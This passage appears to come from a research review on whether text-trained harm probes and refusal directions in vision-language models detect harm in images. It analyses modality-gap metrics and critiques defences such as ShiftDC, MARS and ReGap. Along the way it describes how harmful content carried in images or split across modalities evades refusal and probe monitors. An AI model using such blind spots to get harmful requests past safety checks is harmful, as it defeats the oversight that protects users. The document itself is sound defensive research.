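| With filler of the same length | 1.8 | −2.2 | 4.0 |

The blank image lowers the probe's scores by 1.2 points on harmful texts and 1.0 on benign ones, so it mostly shifts both classes by a similar amount. Filler accounts for only 0.2 points of each drop. Photographs bring the two classes' scores closer together, which suggests that ordinary visual content interferes with detecting harm in the text.

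Now suppose that harmful photographs, each with a neutral question, average 0.6, and that the harmful texts in the table describe the same scenes and are followed by the same question. The photographs average 1.4 points lower than the text alone, but 0.2 points lower than the same text with a blank image. Only the 0.2-point difference might be related to how the model represents harm in pictures.

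## Measuring the gap with centroids, separability and directions

If harmful photographs still score lower than equally explicit text with a blank image attached, the rest of the drop may come from the geometry of the activations. Many papers measure that geometry by calculating how far image activations lie from text activations, a distance called the modality gap. A larger gap does not necessarily mean worse transfer, because most gap metrics count movement in every direction, while a linear probe responds only to movement along its weight vector w.

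### Defining the metrics

For N matched pairs, half of them harmful, let tᵢ be the text activation of pair i and vᵢ its image activation. Both should come from the same layer and equivalent token positions, because the gap varies with both. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala et al., 2026) found that in PaliGemma-3B, text tokens change sharply at layer 7 while image tokens barely change.

The simplest metric is the centroid distance, which is the length of the modality offset:

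D = ‖μ(image) − μ(text)‖

The raw distance D is hard to interpret because activations in one layer or model can be many times longer than in another. Dividing by the spread within each modality gives a more comparable distance, D/S, where S² is the mean squared distance of an input from the centroid of its own modality, with both modalities weighted equally. Both distances measure how far apart the groups are, but not whether the displacement lies along the probe direction w. The shift in the mean probe score, w·(μ(image) − μ(text)), measures the displacement along w.

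Separability is the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell image activations from text activations:

A = ½ (share of images labelled "image" + share of texts labelled "text")

A classifier that predicts modality must be tested on inputs it hasn't seen, and chance accuracy is 50%. High accuracy shows that some combination of coordinates predicts the modality, but not that the probe uses those coordinates. Because images have their own tokens, accuracy close to 100% is unsurprising and isn't a concern.

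Paired cosine similarity compares each image with its own text:

C = (1/N) Σ cos(tᵢ, vᵢ)

Cosine similarity measures overall resemblance. As in the earlier example with three coordinates, a large component shared by all prompts can keep it near 1 even if the image's representation has lost its entire harm component.

The U-Score deals with the shared component by subtracting the average similarity of mismatched pairs:

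U = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(tᵢ, vᵢ) − (1/(N(N − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(tᵢ, vⱼ)

Verma and colleagues introduced the U-Score to choose a layer for their detector. They averaged activations over all tokens and applied the score to sentences and their translations, and to images and captions from MM-Vet v2. For images in Molmo-7B, it peaked at layer 22 of 28. A high U-Score shows that images resemble their own texts more than other texts, but a model can achieve that by distinguishing topics, such as dogs and motorways. Molmo-7B also wrote the captions, so they mention only what the model detected in the images, which probably raised the score.

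The U-Score would be better suited to harm if its mismatched average used only pairs that differ in harm and little else, such as the burglar and the locksmith at the same door. Without that change, it is reasonable to use the score for choosing a layer, but it measures the transfer of harm poorly.

The most useful metrics compare harm directions. Researchers compute a difference of means in each modality:

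d(text) = μ(harmful text) − μ(benign text)

d(image) = μ(harmful images) − μ(benign images)

The cosine between d(image) and d(text) measures how closely the two directions agree. The length ratio, ‖d(image)‖ / ‖d(text)‖, compares the distance between the classes in images with the distance in text. Any offset shared by harmful and benign images cancels when one class centroid is subtracted from the other, so neither number measures how far the images as a whole are displaced from the text.

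For a difference-of-means probe, multiplying the cosine by the length ratio gives the share of the text's class gap that remains in the image scores. With a cosine of 0.8 and a length ratio of 0.5, 40% of the gap remains. The weights of a logistic regression probe may point in a different direction, so calculating (w·d(image)) / (w·d(text)) directly is better there.

### A two-dimensional example

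An invented example with two coordinates shows how the metrics can mislead. Let x be harm and y be modality. Harmful text is at (1, 0), benign text is at (−1, 0), and the probe classifies inputs as harmful when x is above 0. The table gives four possible pairs of positions for the images, with the harmful image first in each pair.

| | (1, 10) and (−1, 10) | (0.2, 10) and (−0.2, 10) | (0, 11) and (0, 9) | (−0.2, 0) and (−2.2, 0) |
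|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of transfer | Perfect | Margin falls to a fifth | Fails | All called benign, ranking intact |
| Centroid distance | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Scaled distance | 10 | 13.9 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Best linear modality classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Paired cosine | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| U-Score | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift in mean score | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Cosine of harm directions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
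| Length ratio | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The first three sets of images have the same centroid distance and perfect separability, yet the probe transfers perfectly to one and not at all to another. In the second set, the probe still classifies both images correctly, but a little noise could cause errors. If every score varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, AUROC would be 0.998 on text and 0.71 on these images.

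The last set has by far the smallest gap and is the hardest to tell from text, yet the probe misses the harmful image in it. Moving the threshold to −1.2 would fix this completely. Someone who looked only at the distance would think this was the safest of the four sets to use with a text probe.

Paired cosine and the U-Score both fall from the first set to the third, but their values are hard to use. The U-Score would be 2 if the images were in the same places as the text. Adding the offset of 10 cuts it to 0.20, although the offset has no effect on the probe. The U-Score is also 0 for both the third and fourth sets, but only one of them has lost the ranking.

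The bottom three rows distinguish all four cases but don't show what caused them. A shift in the mean score means the probe needs a new threshold. A low length ratio means the classes have moved closer together, and a low cosine means the difference between them points in a different direction.

### Large gaps with good transfer, and the reverse

Something like the first column occurs in CLIP, which turns each input into a single vector called an embedding. In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) studied the vector from each caption's embedding to its image's embedding. They averaged these vectors for each kind of object in COCO, a large set of captioned photographs. The averages were nearly the same for every kind of object, with a length of 0.88 ± 0.04 and a cosine of 0.94 ± 0.04 with the overall average. The gap was also nearly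 perpendicular to the directions in which images differed from each other.

Under those conditions, a linear classifier can ignore the gap. Let g be the constant gap, so that an image embedding is v = t + g. A penalty on large weights leaves no weight on directions in which the training data doesn't vary. If g is such a direction, then w·g = 0 and

w·v + b = w·(t + g) + b = w·t + b

The image and its caption get the same score, however long g is. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues prove a version of this for classifiers fitted with a regularised squared loss.

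Real embeddings meet the conditions only roughly. For individual pairs, the gap had an average length of 1.18 and a cosine of only 0.70 with the average gap. The part specific to each pair is therefore about as long as the part all pairs share (both roughly 0.83), and averaging over a class hides this variation.

Their main transfer test ran from images to text, the opposite direction to a text-trained harm probe. A linear classifier trained on image embeddings to detect 80 kinds of object had a macro F1 score of 67.9% on images and 54.3% on captions. (F1 combines missed objects and false alarms, and macro F1 averages it over the kinds of object.) The predictions for an image and its caption agreed 96.4% of the time, but a random classifier reached 86.4%. Subtracting each modality's mean raised the caption score to 61.7%, which recovered just over half of the loss. Some of the remaining loss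 is probably due to the captions, which rarely mention every object in the image.

So transfer survived a large gap, with some loss. Closing the gap can also make transfer much worse, as Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) found with CLIP in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. They fine-tuned the model on COCO in several ways, then classified ImageNet photographs by finding the class name with the closest text embedding.

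| Training | Centroid distance | Modality classifier | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 0.88 | 99.98% | 51.9% |
| 1% mixing of modalities | 0.12 | 74.32% | 54.0% |
| 50% mixing of modalities | 0.05 | 54.02% | 46.3% |
| Standard loss, high temperature | 0.02 | 50.12% | 15.5% |

CLIP's training loss trains it to pick the right caption out of a batch. Temperature sets how heavily the loss penalizes near misses, and mixing requires the model to distinguish an image from other images as well as from the wrong captions. The high-temperature model has almost no gap, and a classifier can't tell its image embeddings from its text embeddings, yet its accuracy is less than a third of the standard model's. A little mixing shrank the gap and slightly improved accuracy. These results show no simple relationship between the gap and transfer.

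Mager and colleagues also created a gap without any difference in content. They trained two image encoders with identical starting weights on two altered copies of the same handwritten digits. At low temperature, one classifier could always identify which encoder had produced an embedding, and another could classify the digit with 92% accuracy.

The digit experiment also shows why distance needs scaling. With mixing at the lowest temperature, the centroids were 0.09 apart, but the classifier still identified the encoder nearly every time. With the standard loss at high temperature, the distance was about 0.07 and the classifier did no better than chance. Embeddings at low temperature occupied a much narrower region, so a similar distance separated them far more cleanly.

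Both studies used separate encoders, and a vision-language model's last-token activation might behave differently. The gap may not be at right angles to the direction a probe uses, and centroid distance doesn't show which way activations shift along that direction. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) found that both safe and unsafe images project strongly onto the text refusal direction in Gemma 3. Zou and colleagues found the opposite shift in older models, where attaching a blank image moved harmful requests towards benign text.

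### Gap size and safety across models

Some evidence that the gap matters for safety comes from comparing whole models. In May 2025, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, measured the gap with the Modality Integration Rate, or MIR. It compares image tokens with text tokens at each layer k and adds up the results:

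MIR = log Σₖ FIDₖ

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term of FID, the Fréchet distance, is the squared distance between the centroids. The second term compares the covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, which describe how the tokens in each group spread out. Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Before computing FID, MIR rescales the tokens so that text tokens have an average length of 1 at every layer, and removes outliers. MIR is a more thorough measure of distance than D, but it contains no information about w.

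Yang and colleagues compared the MIR of five models with their share of unsafe replies to HADES, a set of 750 harmful prompts with matching images. Models with larger gaps tended to give more unsafe replies. The correlation was 0.78 for the gap measured after pretraining, the stage where the model first learns to use images, and 0.71 for the gap measured after fine-tuning.

With only five models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.78 would run from about −0.3 to 0.98 even if the models were independent, and they are closely related. Four of those listed with their MIR are versions of LLaVA, two with 7B parameters and two with 13B, and models of the same size share their pretraining. The fifth is ShareGPT4V, which Yang and colleagues trained on a quarter of its original data. There are therefore only three different pretraining gaps. The 7B versions of LLaVA have a larger gap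 than the 13B ones, but their smaller language model could also make them less safe for other reasons.

A correlation across many varied models would show that the gap helps predict which models are unsafe, but not that it causes unsafe replies. It would be even weaker evidence about a probe, because the gap could differ between models for one reason while some images within each model get low probe scores for another. To support a claim about transfer, researchers have to compare probe scores within a model.

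Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is better evidence. They added a penalty on the distance between image and text tokens during pretraining. On HADES, the average share of unsafe replies fell from 65% to 54% for LLaVA-7B and from 47% to 33% for ShareGPT4V. The penalty may have changed other things too, as LLaVA's average on general benchmarks slipped from 49.6 to 48.5, but the results suggest that something associated with the gap affects safety.

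The HADES prompts are openly harmful in text, while MM-SafetyBench and FigStep pair mild text with harm in the image. On those two tests, LLaVA's average share of unsafe replies fell only from 39% to 38%. ShareGPT4V improved by 5 points on them and by 14 on HADES. Closing the gap therefore seems to have helped mostly with refusing harmful text when an image is present, and much less with harm in the image itself, which a study of harmful photographs needs to measure.

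### Direction and length in AdvBench-Omni

Wang, Li and colleagues applied the direction metrics to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B using AdvBench-Omni, their set of requests in typed, rendered, spoken and split forms. They call their vectors refusal vectors but compute them as harmful minus benign, so the vectors are harm directions in the sense used here.

| Form of the request | Cosine with the text direction | Length ratio | Product |
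|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered as an image | 0.941 | 0.948 | 0.89 |
| Spoken | 0.974 | 1.007 | 0.98 |
| Rendered as a video | 0.896 | 0.853 | 0.76 |
| Split between text and another modality | 0.73 to 0.86 | 0.45 to 0.72 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The last column is calculated from the published numbers, and for split requests it gives the range from the lowest possible combination to the highest. The class gap for images of the complete request was about 89% of the gap for text, so a difference-of-means probe should transfer to them well. These images are rendered text, so the result is weak evidence about photographs. Rendering also preserves any difference in style between the harmful requests, which came from AdvBench, and the benign ones, which came from elsewhere.

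For split requests, the direction turned by about 31 to 43 degrees and lost 28% to 55% of its length. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute 88.3% of the variance to magnitude and 9.8% to direction, and conclude that the signal mainly shrinks. The ranges support that conclusion, but the variance percentages are hard to trust.

The main text of the paper describes a decomposition with logarithms. This would work well, because the logarithm of the product of the cosine and the length ratio is the sum of their logarithms. On the logarithmic scale, shrinkage accounts for 72% of the drop at the bottom of both ranges and 69% at the top. The formula in the appendix instead adds the variance of the activations' lengths to the variance of their cosines with the text direction. Doubling the length of every activation would quadruple the first variance and leave the second unchanged, so shares computed that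 way depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

Wang, Li and colleagues also followed harmful inputs through the layers by projecting them onto the text direction, on a scale where benign text averages 0 and harmful text averages 1. The projection of harmful split requests rose to about 0.95 at layer 12, then fell abruptly and settled at about 0.7. This measure combines the displacement of split requests from text with the narrowing of their class gap, because its zero point is benign text rather than benign split requests. The class gap for split requests is at most 0.62 times the gap for text. If both results describe the same layers, benign split requests must project a little above benign text, which accounts for the difference.

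Steering gives some support to a direction shared by text and images. Adding a small multiple of the text direction to the activations raised the refusal rate from 78.9% to 91.9% on harmful requests split between text and image, while the share of benign requests that the model answered stayed at 88.8%. A direction fitted to several modalities did about equally well, with 91.0% of harmful requests refused and 89.0% of benign requests answered. The text direction can therefore still trigger refusals when an image is present, but this doesn't establish that the model encodes harm from the image along that direction.

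### Dilution shortens the direction too

It is tempting to read a shorter harm direction as a fault in the model's geometry, but a set of weak images would shorten it in the same way. Suppose images and text have identical geometry, apart perhaps from a constant offset, and only a share p of the "harmful" images show any harm. Let H be the mean activation of the images that do, let B be the mean of the benign images, and assume that the failed images resemble benign ones. Then

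μ(harmful images) = pH + (1 − p)B

d(image) = pH + (1 − p)B − B = p(H − B) = p·d(text)

If only a fraction p of the pictures show the harm, the cosine between the image and text directions stays at 1, but the ratio of their lengths falls to p. For example, if half the pictures fail to show the harm, the image direction is half as long as the text direction, even though nothing is wrong with the model. The same weak pictures also lower AUROC, so a researcher could easily mistake both effects of the bad dataset for separate evidence about geometry.

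Dilution can turn the direction as well, if the failed images differ from the benign ones in some harmless way such as style or subject. Let u be that difference. Then

d(image) = p·d(text) + (1 − p)·u

In a made-up case where p is 0.5 and u is perpendicular to d(text) and 0.8 times as long, the cosine is 0.78 and the length ratio is 0.64. Both fall within the ranges for split requests in AdvBench-Omni.

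AdvBench-Omni contains no failed pictures, since its images show words. But its split requests use milder wording, and the model has to combine the two halves. If it combines them in half the cases and treats the rest as harmless questions, the averages follow the formula exactly. The published cosines and lengths can't distinguish a model that represents every split request more weakly from one that misses the harm in some of them.

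Researchers can use human ratings to separate dilution from geometry. If they compute a direction for each category, the shares of images in which Giakoumoglou and colleagues' raters found the intended harm imply that dilution alone would give a length ratio of 0.89 for gore and 0.35 for self-harm. A measured ratio of 0.35 for gore would need another explanation. If the measured ratios follow the ratings closely across many categories, dilution probably causes most of the shrinkage.

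The individual scores can also help distinguish cases in which the direction metrics are identical. Suppose harmful and benign texts have mean scores of 2 and −2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the length ratio for images is 0.5. If half of the harmful images have lost all of their harm signal, the harmful scores have two peaks and an overall standard deviation of 2.2, and AUROC is 0.75. If every harmful image has lost half of its harm signal, the scores have one peak and a standard deviation of 1, and AUROC is 0.92.

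A single peak still doesn't prove that the geometry causes the gap, because images that are all half as explicit as their texts would also produce one.

### Noise, ceilings and null directions

Activations have thousands of coordinates, and most studies have only hundreds of inputs. This makes groups look easier to separate and directions look less alike than many people expect.

A linear boundary can divide any D + 1 points in D dimensions into any two groups, unless the points line up in special ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations have 3,584 coordinates, so a linear classifier can perfectly separate 1,000 of them even with labels assigned by coin flips. That classifier would do no better than chance on new inputs, so a modality classifier's accuracy on its training data doesn't show that image and text activations differ.

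A classifier can also separate new images from new texts accurately when the difference between them barely affects the probe. Suppose images differ from text by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 3,584 independent coordinates. Together these differences make a distance of 6 standard deviations, so a simple classifier fitted to 500 images and 500 texts would get about 99% of new inputs right. But along a typical direction, such as one a probe might use, the shift is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The scaled centroid distance is also 0.1, because S adds up the spread over all the coordinates.

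Two estimates of the same direction can look very different. Suppose the true harm direction is 4 standard deviations long and the other assumptions are the same. With 100 harmful and 100 benign inputs, each estimated direction contains far more noise than signal, and the expected cosine between two independent estimates is about 0.18. With 1,000 inputs per class, it is 0.69. Real coordinates are correlated, which usually makes the problem less severe, but you can't know how severe it is without checking.

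The check is a split-half ceiling. Researchers divide the texts into two random halves, compute a direction from each, and take the cosine between them, r(text). They do the same with images to get r(image). Even if images and text share exactly the same direction, the expected cosine between a direction from half of the images and one from half of the texts is only

ceiling = √(r(text) · r(image))

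Dividing the measured cosine by the ceiling gives an estimate of the true cosine. For example, if r(text) is 0.6 and r(image) is 0.5, the ceiling is 0.55, and a measured cosine of 0.45 becomes 0.82 after correction. Without the correction, 0.45 would suggest a large change of direction. Averaging over many random splits is best because a single split can be unrepresentative.

Noise also hides shrinkage, because it adds length to both directions. In the example with 100 inputs per class, a true length ratio of 0.5 would come out as about 0.93. Multiplying the two halves' directions together avoids this, because their noise is independent and averages out. With A and B for the halves, a better estimate of the length ratio is

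√[(d_A(image) · d_B(image)) / (d_A(text) · d_B(text))]

AdvBench-Omni uses the same 520 harmful and 500 benign requests in every form, so any accidental feature of those requests appears in both the text direction and the image direction. This probably raises the cosine of 0.941 for rendered images. To remove the effect, the text direction must be computed from one half of the requests and the image direction from the other half.

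Changing the dataset further lowers the cosine we can realistically expect. D'Incà and colleagues compute refusal directions from two different sets of text and use the cosine between them to help choose a layer. Comparing harm directions from two text datasets in the same way would give a good baseline for images from a new source. If the two text directions have a cosine of only 0.7, a cosine of 0.65 between text and image directions is little evidence of a modality effect.

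Researchers need to know what cosine to expect when images and text share no harm direction. Random vectors with 3,584 independent coordinates have cosines with a standard deviation of 0.017, so a cosine of 0.1 would look highly significant. But activations tend to vary mostly along a small number of directions. With effectively only 50 directions, the standard deviation would be 0.14, and a cosine of 0.1 could easily occur by chance.

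Shuffling the labels gives a fairer comparison. The researcher randomly reassigns the "harmful" and "benign" labels among the images, recomputes d(image), takes its cosine with d(text), and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If the images come in matched pairs, such as the burglar and the locksmith, the researcher should swap labels only within each pair. Otherwise, the labels should be shuffled within each topic. This preserves the topics and the spread of the activations, and removes only the link with harm. The real cosine should be higher than almost all the shuffled ones.

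Suresh and colleagues used both kinds of control when they steered models with their direction for refusing unanswerable questions: a random vector of the same length, and a vector computed from labels shuffled within question categories. Neither control clearly raised refusals, and the real direction raised them by 4.9 to 11.9 percentage points more than the controls did. They made only one vector of each kind per model, and acknowledge that this doesn't show how much such vectors vary. Running a model again for a thousand control vectors would take a lot of compute, but a cosine needs only stored activations, so a thousand shuffles should take minutes.

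## Testing whether harm information is lost or only displaced

A text probe can give harmful images low scores even when the model retains the information about harm. The activations may encode it along a different direction from the one the probe measures, or along the same direction with every score shifted. Training a second probe on images helps tell these cases apart.

### The train-and-test grid

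Researchers usually train one probe on text and one on images, then test both on inputs not used to train either. In the table, "text to image" means training on text and testing on images.

| Text to text | Text to image | Image to image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The text probe transfers |
| High | Low accuracy, high AUROC | High | Image scores have shifted along the probe's direction |
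| High | Low AUROC | High | The model encodes harm in images along another direction |
| High | Low AUROC | Low | The information is gone, the images show little harm, or the image probe had too little data |

An image probe can also do well by recognising where the pictures came from. The fourth combination, testing the image probe on text, helps check for this. If the probe also separates harmful from benign text, it has probably learned something about harm.

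Zou and colleagues ran the first three combinations in February 2025 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, both now long outdated. They used only the eight MM-SafetyBench topics with clear-cut harm, and made the text versions by replacing each picture with a caption. At the middle layers, probes trained on text were about 90% accurate on text and 60% on images, while probes trained on images were about 65% accurate on images. Guessing would give 50%. The text probe classified about 95% of the safe image inputs as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones.

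The 65% is the most important of these numbers. It suggests that even a probe trained on images can barely detect the harm, so most of the information is either missing or in a form that no linear probe can use. Two other things could also produce a number this low.

First, the test sample is small. Each class had 160 instructions, 128 for training and 32 for testing. Each instruction had three images (a generated picture, an image of words, and both together), but these share a topic, so the test set is equivalent to between 64 and 192 independent cases. With 64, the 95% confidence interval around 65% runs from about 53% to 77%. The true figure is therefore clearly below the result for text, but it could plausibly be 60% or 75%.

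Few training examples do more damage, because they lower the accuracy itself. Suppose that LLaVA-1.5-7B's 4,096 coordinates vary independently and that an ideal linear classifier could separate the image classes with 90% accuracy. A difference-of-means classifier fitted to 128 inputs per class would then reach only about 65%. Real coordinates are correlated, so the loss is probably smaller. With 400 independent coordinates, a measured 65% would correspond to an ideal accuracy of about 77%. The text probe had just as few examples, but its classes may have been further apart, in which case noise from the small sample would lower its accuracy less.

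An easy way to check whether the probe has enough training data is to train it on 32, 64 and 128 instructions per class. If accuracy is still rising at 128, the probe needs more. There is some reason to expect that a probe can do better, since the detector that Hua and colleagues trained on several datasets reached an AUROC of 0.986 with LLaVA's activations, although its inputs included harmful text.

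Accuracy on images could also be low because many of the "unsafe" images don't show any harm. Suppose a probe were right 90% of the time both on benign images and on images that show harm, and scored the remaining "unsafe" images like benign ones. Its accuracy would be 0.5 + 0.4p, where p is the share of "unsafe" images that show harm. An accuracy of 65% would then mean that only 37.5% of the "unsafe" images show harm. That seems low for this dataset, because two thirds of the images contained harmful words, but models this old may not have read them reliably. Reporting accuracy separately for pictures and for images of words would help test this explanation.

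### How much a new threshold could recover

The shares of safe and unsafe images that the text probe classified as "safe" can be used to estimate how far the image scores have shifted and how much the gap between the classes has narrowed. The illustrative calculation below approximates the scores in each class as normally distributed with equal variance.

If 95% of safe images fall below the threshold, their average is 1.645 standard deviations below it. If 70% of unsafe images fall below it, their average is 0.524 below. With Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution below x:

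separation = 1.645 − 0.524 = 1.12

AUROC = Φ(1.12/√2) = 0.79

best accuracy = Φ(1.12/2) = 71%

For text, 90% accuracy with equal errors in the two classes puts each average 1.28 standard deviations from the threshold.

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of unsafe inputs | 1.28 | −0.52 |
| Average score of safe inputs | −1.28 | −1.64 |
| Separation | 2.56 | 1.12 |
| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.79 |
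| Accuracy at the text threshold | 90% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy at the best threshold | 90% | 71% |

Moving the threshold would recover about 9 of the 27.5 points lost. The rest of the loss comes from the narrower separation between safe and unsafe scores, which on images is only 44% of what it is on text. If scores are equally spread in text and images, scores fell by 1.8 standard deviations for unsafe inputs but only 0.4 for safe ones.

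The estimate is also another reason to doubt the 65%. Training a probe on images could have produced the text probe's direction with a better threshold, which would have scored about 71%. A lower score means that training probably didn't find the best direction available. But the difference is well within the sampling error, so this is only weak evidence.

All these figures are rough. The estimated AUROC would be 0.70 if the text probe had classified 90% of safe images as safe instead of 95%, and 0.86 if it had classified 98% as safe.

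The normal approximation could also be wrong. Suppose that 29% of the unsafe images keep a strong harm signal, which the probe catches nine times out of ten, and the other 71% score exactly like safe images. The probe again calls 95% of the safe images and 70% of the unsafe ones "safe", but the AUROC is about 0.64 and no threshold gets above 63% accuracy, so changing the threshold would barely help. A histogram of the scores would distinguish the two cases.

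### Replacing the image's score with its caption's

Zou and colleagues concluded that images push activations towards "safe", and built a correction called ShiftDC. For each input, the model first writes a caption of the image. ShiftDC then compares the activation v of the input with the image to the activation t of the input with the caption, and removes the part of the difference that lies along s, the direction from harmful to benign text:

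v′ = v − [(v − t)·s / ‖s‖²] s

The method works fairly well as a defence. The share of requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered without a refusal phrase fell from 69.3% to 39.7% on MM-SafetyBench's images of words, and from 45.4% to 38.0% on its generated pictures. When asked directly whether harmless requests were harmful, the models rarely gave more false alarms than before.

After the correction, a plot of the activations showed safe and unsafe image inputs clearly apart. It is tempting to conclude that the harm information was in the image activations all along and only needed moving back. But taking the dot product of the formula with s gives

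v′·s = v·s − (v − t)·s = t·s

ShiftDC copies the score along s from the caption, so the corrected input has exactly the same score as its caption. The classes would therefore separate along s even if the original image activation contained no harm information. The caption does show that the model can detect the harm and describe it. However, the model's input also included the request when it generated the caption, and being able to describe a picture doesn't mean that harm information is present at the position where the probe is applied.

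Zou and colleagues also compared successful and failed attacks. The average shift in activations from caption to image had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the direction towards "safe" for successful attacks, and below 0.2 for failed ones. This fits their explanation, but they measured activations at the last token, where an input may look "safe" simply because the model is about to answer it.

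### Centring on coloured images

D'Incà and colleagues avoided captions in a method they published in June 2026, called MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering). They computed a text direction d from harmful prompts that a model refused and ordinary prompts that it answered, so d mixes harm with refusal. They then asked models to caption safe and unsafe images from ViSU, a set of paired pictures, and measured how well d separated the two:

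separation score = average cos(h, d) for unsafe images − average cos(h, d) for safe images

The separation score was low in Qwen3-VL, InternVL 3.5 and Gemma 3. In Gemma 3 it was close to zero, because the activations for safe and unsafe images both pointed strongly towards refusal. D'Incà and colleagues then subtracted the average activation of randomly coloured images, which have no content, from every image activation. This centring raised the score across layers in all three models, and the researchers concluded that it had recovered the safety information.

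The score doesn't support that conclusion. Subtracting a constant can't change the difference between two dot products:

(h₁ − c)·d − (h₂ − c)·d = h₁·d − h₂·d

Centring changes every dot product by the same amount, c·d, so the AUROC stays the same. Cosines change because they are divided by the length of the activation, which centring shortens.

Suppose an unsafe image has a safety component of +1, a safe image has one of −1, and they share a component of 10 at right angles to d. Centring removes the shared component.

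| | Unsafe image | Safe image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine before centring | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.2 |
| Cosine after centring | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Dot product before centring | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Dot product after centring | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Centring raises the separation score tenfold, but a linear probe could separate the images exactly as well before centring. Real images also differ in content, which would keep the centred cosines well below 1, but the score would still rise for the same reason. Reporting the AUROC of the raw dot products would have shown directly how much information was present before centring.

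Centring is still useful because it moves the threshold. MARS steers an input towards refusal only if its centred dot product with d, (h − c)·d, is positive. This is the same as requiring h·d > c·d, so the threshold is the score of a plain coloured image. Without centring, the threshold is zero, and nearly every image may be above it. The table gives the percentage of safe and unsafe ViSU images that each model refused to caption.

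| Model | Unmodified (safe / unsafe) | Steering without centring | Steering with centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 99.2 / 97.1 | 7.3 / 68.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 0.5 / 11.2 | 63.9 / 72.8 | 10.3 / 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.1 / 14.2 | 14.8 / 97.9 | 2.2 / 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.1 / 22.9 | 5.3 / 66.4 | 0.6 / 51.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.1 / 18.2 | 4.0 / 26.4 | 1.3 / 43.3 |

In the first four models, centring lowered both refusal rates, as a stricter threshold would. Gemma 3 instead refused more unsafe images after centring, which a stricter threshold alone can't explain. But steering without centring may have garbled many of Gemma 3's replies, since it also cut the model's accuracy on a general benchmark from 26.5% to 17.2%.

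These refusal rates are much better evidence than the separation score. Molmo2 normally refused almost none of the images, safe or unsafe. With a direction computed from text and a constant computed from coloured squares, it refused 68% of the unsafe images and 7% of the safe ones. The instruction was always to write a caption, so the difference must come from the images, and the model's activations must contain something that distinguishes the unsafe ones from the safe ones. Some of that could be a difference in style or source rather than harm.

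Estimating the offset also takes few images. MARS used 128 coloured images, but eight gave nearly the same refusal rates in most of the models.

### Subtracting drift

Guo and colleagues tested displacement by intervening on it in May 2026. They took 472 harmful requests in text and in other forms, including images, audio and video, and averaged the change in activation from text to the other forms. They call this change drift. They then removed the part of it that lay along the text refusal direction r:

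g = g(raw) − [g(raw)·r / ‖r‖²] r

The result, g, is at right angles to r, so adding or subtracting it doesn't directly change an input's refusal score at that layer.

They next measured conditional refusal separability, which is how well r separates refused from answered harmful requests at a given amount of drift. For inputs with similar drift, they computed a silhouette coefficient from the refusal scores. The coefficient compares each input's distance from its own group, refused or answered, with its distance from the other group. It is near 1 when the groups are far apart and near 0 when they overlap. In all three models tested, as drift increased, separability fell and the models answered more harmful requests.

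This pattern doesn't show that drift causes the overlap. Inputs of the same form had similar amounts of drift, and image-only inputs had the most, so comparing high drift with low drift mostly means comparing images with other forms. If harmful images are also less explicit than harmful speech or text, the same pattern would appear even if drift had no effect. A fairer test would compare separability across amounts of drift within one form.

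The intervention is more convincing. Guo and colleagues subtracted a multiple of g from the activations at every layer:

h′ = h − λg

As λ increased, the models generally answered fewer harmful requests, although large values also damaged their general ability. Because g is at right angles to r, the subtraction didn't directly add refusal. Refusal scores rose in later layers, as the models processed the corrected activations. They rose much more for harmful inputs than for benign ones, and most of all for harmful inputs that the models originally answered.

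The test leaves the images unchanged and subtracts the same vector at a given layer for every image, so the vector contains no information about whether a particular image shows a bomb or a loaf of bread. If the model treats the two differently after the subtraction, the difference must already have been in their activations. This counts against the harm information being entirely missing from the image or from the model's representation of it.

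The final method, ReGap, makes a small correction first and applies a stronger one if the refusal score rises enough. The table gives the percentage of harmful image requests that each model answered, counting only requests that a judge thought the model had understood. Guo and colleagues also ran ShiftDC for comparison.

| Model | Unmodified | ReGap | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 82.1 | 17.1 | 53.0 |
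| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 86.4 | 30.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 83.8 | 48.5 | 54.1 |

For a study of transfer, the fixed subtraction is cleaner evidence than ReGap, because ReGap's threshold was fitted to separate harmful from benign inputs. The improvement also varied by benchmark and, within MM-SafetyBench, by model. On that benchmark, ReGap cut the share of requests answered from 76.8% to 14.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, but only from 69.8% to 65.4% for MiniCPM-o-4.5.

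### How drift could contain a difference in harm

Guo and colleagues estimated drift only from harmful requests. If the images were milder than the text, the average change would include a loss of harm as well as an effect of modality. Let m be the effect of modality, u the harm direction and k the amount of harm lost. Then

g = m − k·u

h − λg = h − λm + λk·u

Subtracting g therefore adds a harm component to every input. Making g perpendicular to the refusal direction doesn't prevent this, because the harm direction can also be nearly perpendicular to it.

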